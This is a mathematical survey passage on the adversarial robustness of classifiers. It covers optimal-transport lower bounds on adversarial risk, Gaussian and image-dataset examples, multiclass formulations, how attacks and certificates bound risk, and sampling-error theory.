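Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) independently proved a similar formula in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. For each input x, N(x) is the set of points the adversary can move it to. A pair (x, x′) has cost 0 if N(x) and N(x′) intersect and cost 1 otherwise. The lowest average cost over all couplings equals 1 − 2R*.

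The proof uses Kantorovich duality, of which Strassen's theorem is a special case. The duality states that the lowest average cost equals the highest value of E[g(x′)] − E[f(x)] over functions that satisfy g(x′) − f(x) ≤ cost(x, x′). Every classifier defines such a pair of functions. Let f(x) be 0 if the classifier predicts the first class throughout N(x), and 1 otherwise. Let g(x′) be 1 if it predicts the second class throughout N(x′), and 0 otherwise. If N(x) and N(x′) intersect, the classifier cannot predict the first class throughout one and the second class throughout the other, so the condition holds. The difference of the averages is 1 minus twice the classifier's adversarial risk. No classifier can therefore have a risk below R*, and the rest of the proof shows that some classifier attains R*.

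This version tests directly whether an adversary can move two inputs to a common point, so it does not need midpoints. It also allows neighbourhoods that are not balls, such as the set of images obtained by changing only part of the original. Pydi and Jog's proof is shorter but applies only to a budget on distance. Bhagoji and colleagues note that, for finite data, the result is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem on the largest matching between two sets of points.

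### Normal distributions

Suppose the two classes are equally likely and normally distributed with means −1 and 1 and variance 1. Let Q(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Pydi and Jog's formula gives R* = Q(1 − ε) when the budget ε is below 1, and R* = 1/2 when it is 1 or more.

| Budget ε | Optimal adversarial risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.159 |
| 0.25 | 0.227 |
| 0.5 | 0.309 |
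| 0.75 | 0.401 |
| 1 or more | 0.500 |

At ε = 0.5, a classifier with its threshold at 0 is wrong about a class-0 input exactly when the input starts at −0.5 or above, which has probability Q(0.5) ≈ 0.309. By symmetry, the error probability is the same for class 1. A deterministic attack is enough to match this risk. If the adversary shifts class 0 right by 0.5 and class 1 left by 0.5, the means become −0.5 and 0.5, and the lowest ordinary risk on the shifted data is also Q(0.5).

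Pydi and Jog's optimal pairing matches x_0 with x_0 + 1 wherever both classes have enough mass, which covers about 62% of each class. Pairing the classes in order from left to right would match every x_0 with x_0 + 2. These pairs are all more than 2ε = 1 apart, so they give a lower bound of zero.

The midpoint attack built from this pairing is randomised. For x below −0.5, class 0 has more mass at x than class 1 has at x + 1, so only a share e^{x + 1/2} of the class 0 mass has a close partner. A class 0 input at −1.5 therefore moves to −1 with probability 0.37 and otherwise stays in place. The plain shift always moves such inputs and forces the same risk, so an optimal attack does not need to randomise here.

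Bhagoji and colleagues show that constant shifts are also optimal in higher dimensions, for classes with means −μ and μ, the same covariance matrix, and any closed, convex, symmetric set of allowed perturbations. The adversary chooses the allowed shift that brings the means closest together, measured relative to the covariance. If the coordinates are independent with variance 1 and each can change by at most ε, the shift sets every coordinate of μ with magnitude at most ε to zero and reduces the magnitude of the others by ε.

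Suppose μ has one coordinate equal to 1 and 100 equal to 0.2, and ε = 0.5. Without an attack, the best classifier uses all 101 coordinates and has a risk of 0.013. Under attack, its risk rises to 0.993 because the adversary can reverse the evidence from all the weak coordinates at once. The best robust classifier uses only the first coordinate and has a risk of 0.309 under attack and 0.159 without one. This example shows the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness that Bhagoji and colleagues derive from their solution.

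In one dimension, the best decision boundary can also change with the adversary's budget ε. Suppose both classes have mean 0, but one has standard deviation 2 and the other 1. Pydi and Jog show that the best classifier predicts the wider class outside an interval [−m, m], where m satisfies f(m + ε) = g(m − ε), f is the density of the wider class and g is the density of the narrower one. Raising ε from 0 to 0.5 moves m from 1.36 to 2.35 and raises the optimal risk from 0.339 to 0.455.

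For uniform distributions on two intervals, the optimal risk is half the share of the longer interval's distribution that lies within 2ε of the shorter interval. Their theorem omits the factor of ½, but the value of D_ε in their proof implies it. For the classes on [0, 2] and [1, 3] used throughout, the optimal risk is ½(0.5 + ε) = 0.25 + ε/2 for ε up to 0.5. The classifier with its threshold at 1.5 attains this risk, so it is optimal for all these budgets.

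A quicker bound follows from Markov's inequality:

R* ≥ ½ [1 − (W_p(ρ_0, ρ_1) / 2ε)^p].

The lower bound based on W_p is often too loose to use, as Pydi and Jog acknowledge. For the normal distributions with means −1 and 1, W_p = 2 for every p, so at ε = 1 the bound is 0, although the lowest achievable risk is 1/2.

### Unequal class probabilities

The formula has a simple form when one class is more common: R* is the most mass that can form close pairs, counting each pair once. Let label 1 be the rarer one. In the 2022 paper, Pydi and Jog write this as

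R* = P(1) · [1 − inf_q D_ε(q, ρ_1)],

where q ranges over probability distributions such that P(1) · q(B) ≤ P(0) · ρ_0(B) for every Borel set B. The distribution q selects the part of the common class that the pairing uses, and the rest stays unpaired. If all of class 1 can find close partners, R* = P(1), and always predicting the common label is optimal.

The proof extends Strassen's theorem to measures of unequal total mass, first for finite sets, using linear programming duality, and then for general distributions, by approximating them with finite ones. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, identify the two-class problem with optimal partial transport, in which some mass may stay where it is.

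For the normal distributions with means −1 and 1, suppose class 0 has probability 0.8. The optimal risk is 0.112 without an attack and 0.186 at ε = 0.5. The adversary's best attack is still to shift each class by 0.5 towards the other, but the best threshold moves from 0.69 to 1.39. The risk under attack is close to the 0.2 that the defender gets by always predicting label 0.

### Bounds for image datasets

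When both classes contain the same number of equally weighted images, finding D_ε is an assignment problem. The task is to pair each image in one class with a different image in the other so that as few pairs as possible are more than 2ε apart. D_ε is the share of pairs more than 2ε apart in the best such pairing.

Pydi and Jog solved this problem for classes 3 and 5 in MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (where these classes are cats and dogs). They drew 5,000 random images per class from the first three datasets. They plotted the bounds for budgets on Euclidean distance and on the largest change in any pixel, and reported very similar results for other pairs of classes.

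Without added noise, the bounds stay at zero even for large budgets, because most images in different classes are far apart. The figures that they quote are for CIFAR-10:

| Metric | Budget | Noise added to the data | Lower bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any pixel | 40/255 | None | 0 |
| Euclidean | 3 | None | 0 |
| Euclidean | 3 | Normal, standard deviation σ* | 0.25 |

A bound of exactly zero means no cat and dog in the data are within 2ε of each other. With 5,000 images per class, one such pair would raise the bound to 1/10,000. The budget of 40/255 is five times the common choice of 8/255, so at the common budget some function classifies all these cats and dogs correctly under attack. One such function gives each image's label to every point within ε of that image.

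These bounds apply to the sampled images under the chosen metric, and they do not measure the performance of any trained model. Even when the bound is zero, training may not find a robust classifier, and a classifier that is robust on the sample may not work on new images. Pydi and Jog expect the optimal risk for the true distribution to be above zero at high budgets.

Bhagoji and colleagues compared their bounds for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the losses of robustly trained networks. The gap grew with the adversary's budget and was especially large for CIFAR-10. Overlap between the classes in the data therefore cannot explain most of those networks' errors.

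Much of the 0.25 bound comes from the noise that Pydi and Jog added to the images. They replaced each image with a normal distribution centred on it, kept the pairing of the original images, and applied the formula for normal distributions to each pair. A pair at distance r > 2ε contributes Q((r/2 − ε)/σ) to the average. They set σ* to half the mean distance between images of the two classes, so a pair at the mean distance contributes Q(1) ≈ 0.16 even when ε = 0.

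The noise is also extreme. If two images typically differ by 0.3 in each of their 3,072 colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1, they are about 17 apart. The noise in each value would then have a standard deviation of about 8, eight times the full range. Pydi and Jog conclude that no algorithm trained with this noise can have an adversarial error rate below 0.25, but the bound applies to a classifier tested on the noisy images, however it was trained, and does not limit its error on the original ones.

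### Three or more classes

With K classes, more than two inputs can meet at one point. Kim and Kwon summarise the solution by García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, which allows classifiers to assign probabilities to labels. Let ν_i be the mass of class i after the attack, weighted by its probability. The best response to the attack is to predict the label with the most mass at each point, so the mass classified correctly is the total mass of the smallest measure λ that is at least as large as every ν_i. The adversary tries to make this total small:

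R* = 1 − min { total mass of λ : λ ≥ ν_i for every i },

where the minimum is over all λ and all attacks within budget.

An equivalent form divides the mass of each class among groups of classes. Within each group, the adversary moves equal amounts of mass from every class to the same points. The classifier can be right about only one of the k classes in a group, so a group with mass m from each class causes errors of mass (k − 1)m. This is a multimarginal transport problem because it couples several distributions at once. With two classes, it reduces to the pairing in D_ε.

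For finite data this is a linear program with one variable for each set of inputs from different classes that the adversary can move to a common point. For each input, the variables of the sets containing it must sum to at most its mass. The program can be huge. Ten classes of 5,000 images each give about 10^37 possible sets, although most contain images too far apart to be moved to a common point. Leaving out the larger sets still gives a valid lower bound on R*, because it only restricts the attack.

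*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the problem to losses other than the 0-1 loss. It cites earlier work, including a 2023 paper by Dai and colleagues on the optimal 0-1 loss against a "test-time attacker" and a 2025 paper by Penka that computes lower bounds by genetic column generation. Column generation solves a large linear program by starting with a few variables and adding others only when they may improve the solution.

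With three classes, the lowest risk depends on more than the distances between pairs of inputs. In an example from Kim and Kwon, three equally likely classes are at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the budget is 1, and distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the two coordinates. The classes are at distance 2 from one another, and the adversary can move all three to the origin, so R* = 2/3. The equilateral triangle in the previous section has the same pairwise distances, but the adversary cannot move all three classes to the same point, and R* = 1/2.

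The optimal risk R* can also jump when the data change only slightly. If the third class in Kim and Kwon's example moves from (−1, 0) to (−1 − δ, 0), for any δ > 0, only the first two classes can still meet, and R* falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Rounding the data or the budget can therefore change a computed bound considerably when many inputs are exactly 2ε apart.

The number of classes also affects whether an optimal attack must split mass. If two classes have the same number of inputs, all equally weighted, an optimal assignment gives each input one partner, so the midpoint attack is a map. If the weights differ, the attack may have to split mass, as in the example with class 1 at −2 and 2. With three classes, it may have to do so even when all the weights are equal, as in the triangle.

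## Reading attack results and finite samples with the kernel definition

For a large neural network, nobody can search through every kernel within the perturbation budget. Researchers instead run attacks, which look for harmful perturbations, or compute certificates, which prove that none exist near a given input. An attack gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk, and a certificate gives an upper bound. Both bounds are usually computed on a finite set of test inputs, which adds sampling error.

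### An attack is one kernel

Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image classifiers, treats each labelled input (x, y) as follows:

1. Draw a starting point at random within distance ε of x.
2. Take a small step that raises the loss, using its gradient. If the step leaves the ball of radius ε around x, return to the nearest point of the ball.
3. Repeat step 2 a fixed number of times and output the final point x′.

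If the gradient is a Borel function, the distribution of x′ given x and y is a Markov kernel, and step 2 keeps it within budget. Its expected loss is therefore one of the numbers whose supremum is R_kernel:

E[loss(x′, y)] ≤ R_kernel(h).

The inequality holds even if the search works badly. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, likewise treat PGD with random restarts as sampling from an implicit distribution of adversarial examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, regard the random starts as a numerical optimisation tool and the best perturbation as deterministic. Both descriptions are correct, and they give the same risk because R_kernel = R_sup.

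An attack gives only a lower bound on the risk, so a failed attack does not prove that the risk is low. In *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained models, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier whose training emphasised the most harmful random perturbations of each image. Its accuracy was 41.8% under PGD with 10 steps, 33.5% with 20 steps and 0% under a Carlini–Wagner attack, which maximises a different function. The corresponding lower bounds are 0.58, 0.67 and 1, so PGD alone would have made a classifier whose risk is 1 look fairly robust.

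Adversarial training has the same problem. It minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the attack inside the training loop is approximate (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026).

A lower bound also applies only to the budget that the attack used. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested the robustness of ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, under several distance measures. On average, a model's worst result was 23.5 percentage points below its result when the attack was limited in how much it could change each pixel.

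### Averaging over starts and keeping the best

Suppose PGD, run from a random start, fools the classifier at a certain input with probability 0.2. Averaging the losses from ten starts still estimates 0.2, with less variance than a single start. Keeping the most harmful of the ten end points is a different attack, which fails only if all ten runs fail.

| Attack | Expected 0-1 loss |
|---|---|
| One random start | 0.2 |
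| Average over ten starts | 0.2 |
| Best of ten independent starts | 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.893 |
| Best of 21 independent starts | 1 − 0.8^21 ≈ 0.991 |
| Worst case | 1 |

The worst case is 1 because the attack sometimes succeeds, so some point within reach fools the classifier.

Keeping the end point with the highest loss also defines a kernel within budget, because the adversary knows the classifier and the label and can compute the loss at all ten points before choosing one. It can also run several different attacks and keep the most harmful result at each input. This combined attack gives a lower bound at least as high as that of any single attack.

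An adversary attacking a randomised classifier has to compare end points by their expected loss. An evaluation that counts an attack as successful if any of ten runs produces an error measures the stronger attacker described earlier, who has several attempts, and can overstate the adversarial risk.

The success probability p(x, y) usually varies between inputs. Keeping the best of k starts then gives a risk of

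E[1 − (1 − p(x, y))^k].

Two classifiers with the same risk from a single start can have very different risks after restarts. If p is 0.2 at every input, ten starts raise the risk from 0.2 to 0.893. If p is 1 at a fifth of the inputs and 0 at the rest, the risk stays at 0.2 for any number of starts. As k grows, the risk approaches the share of inputs with p > 0. That share can be below R_sup, because some inputs may have errors within budget that the search never reaches. The risk may therefore stop rising after many restarts and still be below the worst case.

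### Certificates bound the risk from above

Brau and colleagues define a certificate as a radius around x within which the classifier's prediction provably stays the same. One way to get a certificate is to limit how quickly the classifier's scores can change. Suppose moving an input by r changes the vector of scores by at most Lr, with both changes measured in the p-norm. By Hölder's inequality, the difference between two scores then changes by at most 2^(1/q) · L · r, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The prediction therefore stays the same within the radius

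C(x) = (highest score − second-highest score) / (2^(1/q) · L).

For Euclidean distance, q = 2, so a margin of 0.8 and L = 1 give a certificate of 0.57, which covers a budget of 0.5. If the best known value of L is 2, the certificate falls to 0.28 and no longer covers that budget, although the prediction may be just as stable.

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may be wrong. Certified robust accuracy therefore counts only inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least ε. For the 0-1 loss, one minus this accuracy is an upper bound on the adversarial risk over all the evaluated inputs.

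A complete verifier would settle every input, but Brau and colleagues report that this problem is NP-complete for standard networks with ReLU activations. Incomplete verifiers solve an easier problem. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes some that use convex relaxations to bound how far a wrong label's score can rise above the right one's. If the bound is negative for every wrong label, the verifier certifies the input; otherwise it leaves the input undecided.

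Noise inside the classifier can also give a guarantee. Suppose the classifier adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of its input before predicting. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) shows that a Euclidean perturbation of size ε then raises the classifier's risk by at most 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This bound is the total variation distance between the noise distributions around the original and perturbed inputs. With ε = σ = 0.5, the increase is at most 0.383. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports over 82% accuracy without an attack and a guaranteed 45% at a budget of 0.5. The certificates from randomised smoothing hold only with a chosen confidence, because the method estimates the most likely label by sampling.

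Attacks and certificates together give an interval for the adversarial risk. Suppose that, out of 1,000 test images, an attack makes the classifier wrong on 180 and a verifier certifies correct predictions on 700. The risk on these images is between 0.18 and 0.30. The other 120 images are undecided, and the gap does not show whether the attack is too weak or the verifier too loose. If a second classifier has an interval from 0.25 to 0.28, the results do not show which of the two is more robust.

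These bounds apply to one classifier, unlike the dataset bounds in the previous section, which apply to every classifier. A certified classifier still gives an upper bound on the optimal risk, because the best classifier's risk can be no higher.

### Fixed noise and the worst case

A fixed noise distribution within budget is also a kernel, but often a weak attack. Suppose the adversary can move an input by up to ε, and the classifier is wrong on a half-space at distance ε/2 from that input. The adversary can always move the input into the half-space. Uniform noise in the ball of radius ε around the input lands there with probability equal to the fraction of the ball's volume inside the half-space.

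| Dimension | Probability that noise causes an error | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.196 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.156 | 1 |

The probability keeps falling as the dimension grows. The part of the ball inside the half-space fits into half of a smaller ball with radius (√3/2)ε, so its share of the volume in d dimensions is at most ½(√3/2)^d. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 colour values, that share is less than 10^(−190). Taking the best of many noise draws would not help, but a gradient step would point straight at the half-space.

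A limit on each pixel has a similar effect. If a linear score gives all 3,072 values equal weight, the adversary can change the score by 96 times the standard deviation that uniform noise with the same budget produces.

### Measures between noise and the worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a family of risks that connects the two extremes. For noise δ and a number q ≥ 1, the risk is

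E_{(x, y)}[ ( E_δ[loss(x + δ, y)^q] )^(1/q) ].

At q = 1, the risk is the average loss under noise. For a smooth loss, it approaches the worst case as q grows. For a half-space in three dimensions with the 0-1 loss, the risk rises from 0.156 at q = 1 to 0.395 at q = 2 and 0.831 at q = 10.

Each of these risks is also a lower bound on R_kernel because, by Hölder's inequality, it is no higher than the risk of a kernel that reweights the noise in proportion to loss^(q−1), making harmful perturbations more likely. Plain random sampling estimates the risk poorly for large q, because a few rare perturbations dominate the average. Rice and colleagues instead sample from noise reweighted by loss^t while raising t from 0 to q, then take the geometric mean of the losses.

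*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) counts an input as an error only if the share of noise perturbations that fool the classifier exceeds a tolerance ρ. In the three-dimensional example, the input is an error for ρ = 0.1 but not for ρ = 0.2. Even at ρ = 0, the measure can miss errors that an adversary would find, because it ignores sets of perturbations with probability zero.

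The analysis of two normal classes uses the same geometry as the half-space example. Against a Euclidean budget ε, the best linear classifier treats each class mean as if it were ε closer to the midpoint between the two means. With a tolerance ρ, this shift shrinks to the distance from the centre at which a half-space cuts off a share ρ of the ball. That distance is ε/2 for ρ = 0.25 in one dimension and for ρ = 0.156 in three. For any fixed ρ > 0, the extra risk compared with the best ordinary classifier falls at least as fast as a multiple of 1/√d as the dimension d grows, but it does not vanish without a tolerance.

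A classifier can meet a strict tolerance and still have almost no resistance to attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 per pixel, Robey and colleagues' classifier was right under at least 99% of noise perturbations for 88.55% of images, but its accuracy under PGD was 0.71%. A classifier trained on PGD attacks scored 82.32% and 47.07% on the same two measures.

Later comparisons show the same contrast. The table gives results from *PRBench* for one network architecture on CIFAR-10. The noise column covers only images that the classifier labels correctly without noise, and the noise changes each pixel by at most 0.03.

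| Training | Accuracy without an attack | Correct under uniform noise | Accuracy under a Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.00% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0.02% |
| With PGD attacks | 83.83% | 99.63% | 49.18% |

The three classifiers are about equally robust to noise. Training against attacks protected slightly better against noise than training with noise did, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by about ten percentage points. If the real disturbance is sensor noise with a known distribution, the noise column is the relevant one, and training against attacks adds little robustness for the accuracy it loses.

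Wang and colleagues consider noise whose distribution is unknown. They take the lowest probability of a correct prediction over a set of allowed noise distributions. If the set contains every distribution within budget, this equals worst-case robustness, because R_kernel = R_sup. In practice they fit mixtures of normal distributions with a small neural network. Their results for a CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 8/255 were:

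| Perturbation | Share of predictions that stay correct |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.30% |
| Learned noise that depends on the input | 95.01% |
| Learned noise that ignores input and label | 91.10% |
| Learned noise that depends on input and label | 90.98% |
| Learned noise that depends on the label | 86.51% |
| PGD with 10 steps | 6.33% |

These figures contradict Wang and colleagues' conclusion that letting the noise depend on more information consistently makes the estimate more conservative. The noise distributions that may depend on the input include those that don't, so the most harmful of them is at least as harmful as the most harmful one that doesn't depend on the input. The measured order is the reverse, which suggests that the fitting procedure did not find the most harmful distributions. The estimates are therefore lower bounds on risk, like those from other attacks, and do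 not guarantee a minimum level of robustness.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* gives a guarantee for a fixed noise distribution. Its theorem uses a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the theorem reduces to Markov's inequality once the divergence is written out. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 wherever the classifier is wrong, so the error rate under noise is at most the average cross-entropy divided by 0.69. If the average is 0.05, the error rate is at most 7.2%. This gives an upper bound on the risk of one kernel but not on R_kernel.

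### Sampling error

If the classifier and attack are fixed in advance, the losses on n independent test inputs are independent draws with mean r, the attack's true risk. With the 0-1 loss, the standard error of the measured risk is √(r(1 − r)/n), which is 0.005 for r = 0.5 and n = 10,000. This standard error already includes the variation from the attack's randomness if the attack uses fresh random numbers for each input.

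Hoeffding's inequality extends the earlier interval to the whole data distribution. With 1,000 images, each end of the interval needs a margin of √(ln 40 / 2000) ≈ 0.043 for 95% confidence overall. This widens the interval from 0.18–0.30 to about 0.137–0.343.

The test inputs must not come from the training set, because reusing training inputs biases the result and a larger sample would not correct that bias. In *PRBench*, the CIFAR-10 classifier trained on PGD attacks was 25 percentage points more accurate under attack on its training images than on new ones.

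### Why a W∞ ball may miss the true distribution

If the true distribution has unbounded support, as a normal distribution does, its W∞ distance from any finite sample is infinite, so enlarging the W∞ ball around the sample cannot account for sampling error. For any radius δ, let A be the set of points further than δ from every sample point. The true distribution gives A positive probability, but no sample point lies within δ of A. By the set formula for W∞ that Pydi and Jog use, the distance therefore exceeds δ. Since δ was arbitrary, the distance is infinite.

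Bounded support does not always solve the problem. Suppose the true distribution puts half its mass at 0 and half at 10, and a sample of 100 has 47 points at 0 and 53 at 10. Turning the sample into the true distribution means moving 3% of the mass by 10, so W∞ = 10, although the average move is only 0.3. A sample of 100 splits evenly, giving W∞ = 0, only about 8% of the time.

The highest risk over a W∞ ball around the sample is the adversarial risk on that sample. It accounts for the adversary's moves but not sampling error, so it can be lower than even the ordinary risk on the true distribution. A p-Wasserstein ball with finite p is better suited to sampling error, because moving a little mass a long way adds little to the p-Wasserstein distance.

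### Central limit theorems for adversarial training

Estimating the optimal adversarial risk from a sample is harder than estimating the risk of a fixed classifier, because the best classifier changes with the sample. The estimate is also biased downwards. For each fixed classifier the risk is linear in the data distribution, so the lowest risk over all classifiers is concave in that distribution, and by Jensen's inequality the average estimate over samples is at most the true optimal risk. In an extreme case, when both classes are equally likely and uniform on [0, 1] and ε = 0, the true optimal risk is 1/2, but the estimate is 0 for any sample of distinct points because some classifier fits that sample perfectly.

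In September 2026, Kim and Kwon proved two central limit theorems for this estimate. Both theorems replace the hard budget with a penalty for moving inputs, which avoids the jumps in the optimal risk described in the previous section. The penalty must be a continuous, symmetric and strictly convex function of the displacement, grow faster than linearly, and satisfy a further condition on its shape. One example is (|x − x′|/ε)^p for Euclidean distance and p > 1, which approaches a hard budget as p grows, except at distance exactly ε.

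Let R*_n be the optimal risk on a sample of size n, with this cost included. The dual problem gives each labelled input a number g(x, y), called its potential, and the optimal risk on the true distribution is one minus the average potential. If the optimal potential is unique, then

√n (R*_n − E[R*_n]) → N(0, Var g(X, Y)) in distribution.

If g has a standard deviation of 0.3, R*_n varies by about 0.003 between samples of 10,000. The theorem describes variation around the average estimate, so it does not measure the downward bias.

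The second theorem removes this limitation by adding noise with a sufficiently smooth density to both the sample and the true distribution. The difference between the two optimal risks, multiplied by √n, then converges to a normal distribution with mean zero and the variance of the noise-averaged potential. The theorem also requires class distributions whose supports have negligible boundaries, and a tail condition that data with bounded support satisfies. It applies to the optimal risk on noisy data, which can differ from the optimal risk on the original data.

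Kim and Kwon prove that the potential is unique for two classes if both have densities and connected supports, and if the optimal solution leaves some mass of at least one class unpaired. If all the mass is paired, adding a constant to one class's potential and subtracting it from the other's preserves optimality but changes the variance, because the number of sample points in each class is random. With three or more classes, uniqueness remains an assumption.

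They also show that the excess adversarial risk of the classifier that is optimal for the sample is at most a constant times the 1-Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution. If the data has a finite third moment, the average distance shrinks with sample size n like n^(−1/2) in one dimension, with an extra factor of √log(1 + n) in two, and like n^(−1/d) in d ≥ 3 dimensions. Halving the average distance in ten dimensions therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data. For bounded data concentrated near a lower-dimensional set, the rate depends on that lower dimension.
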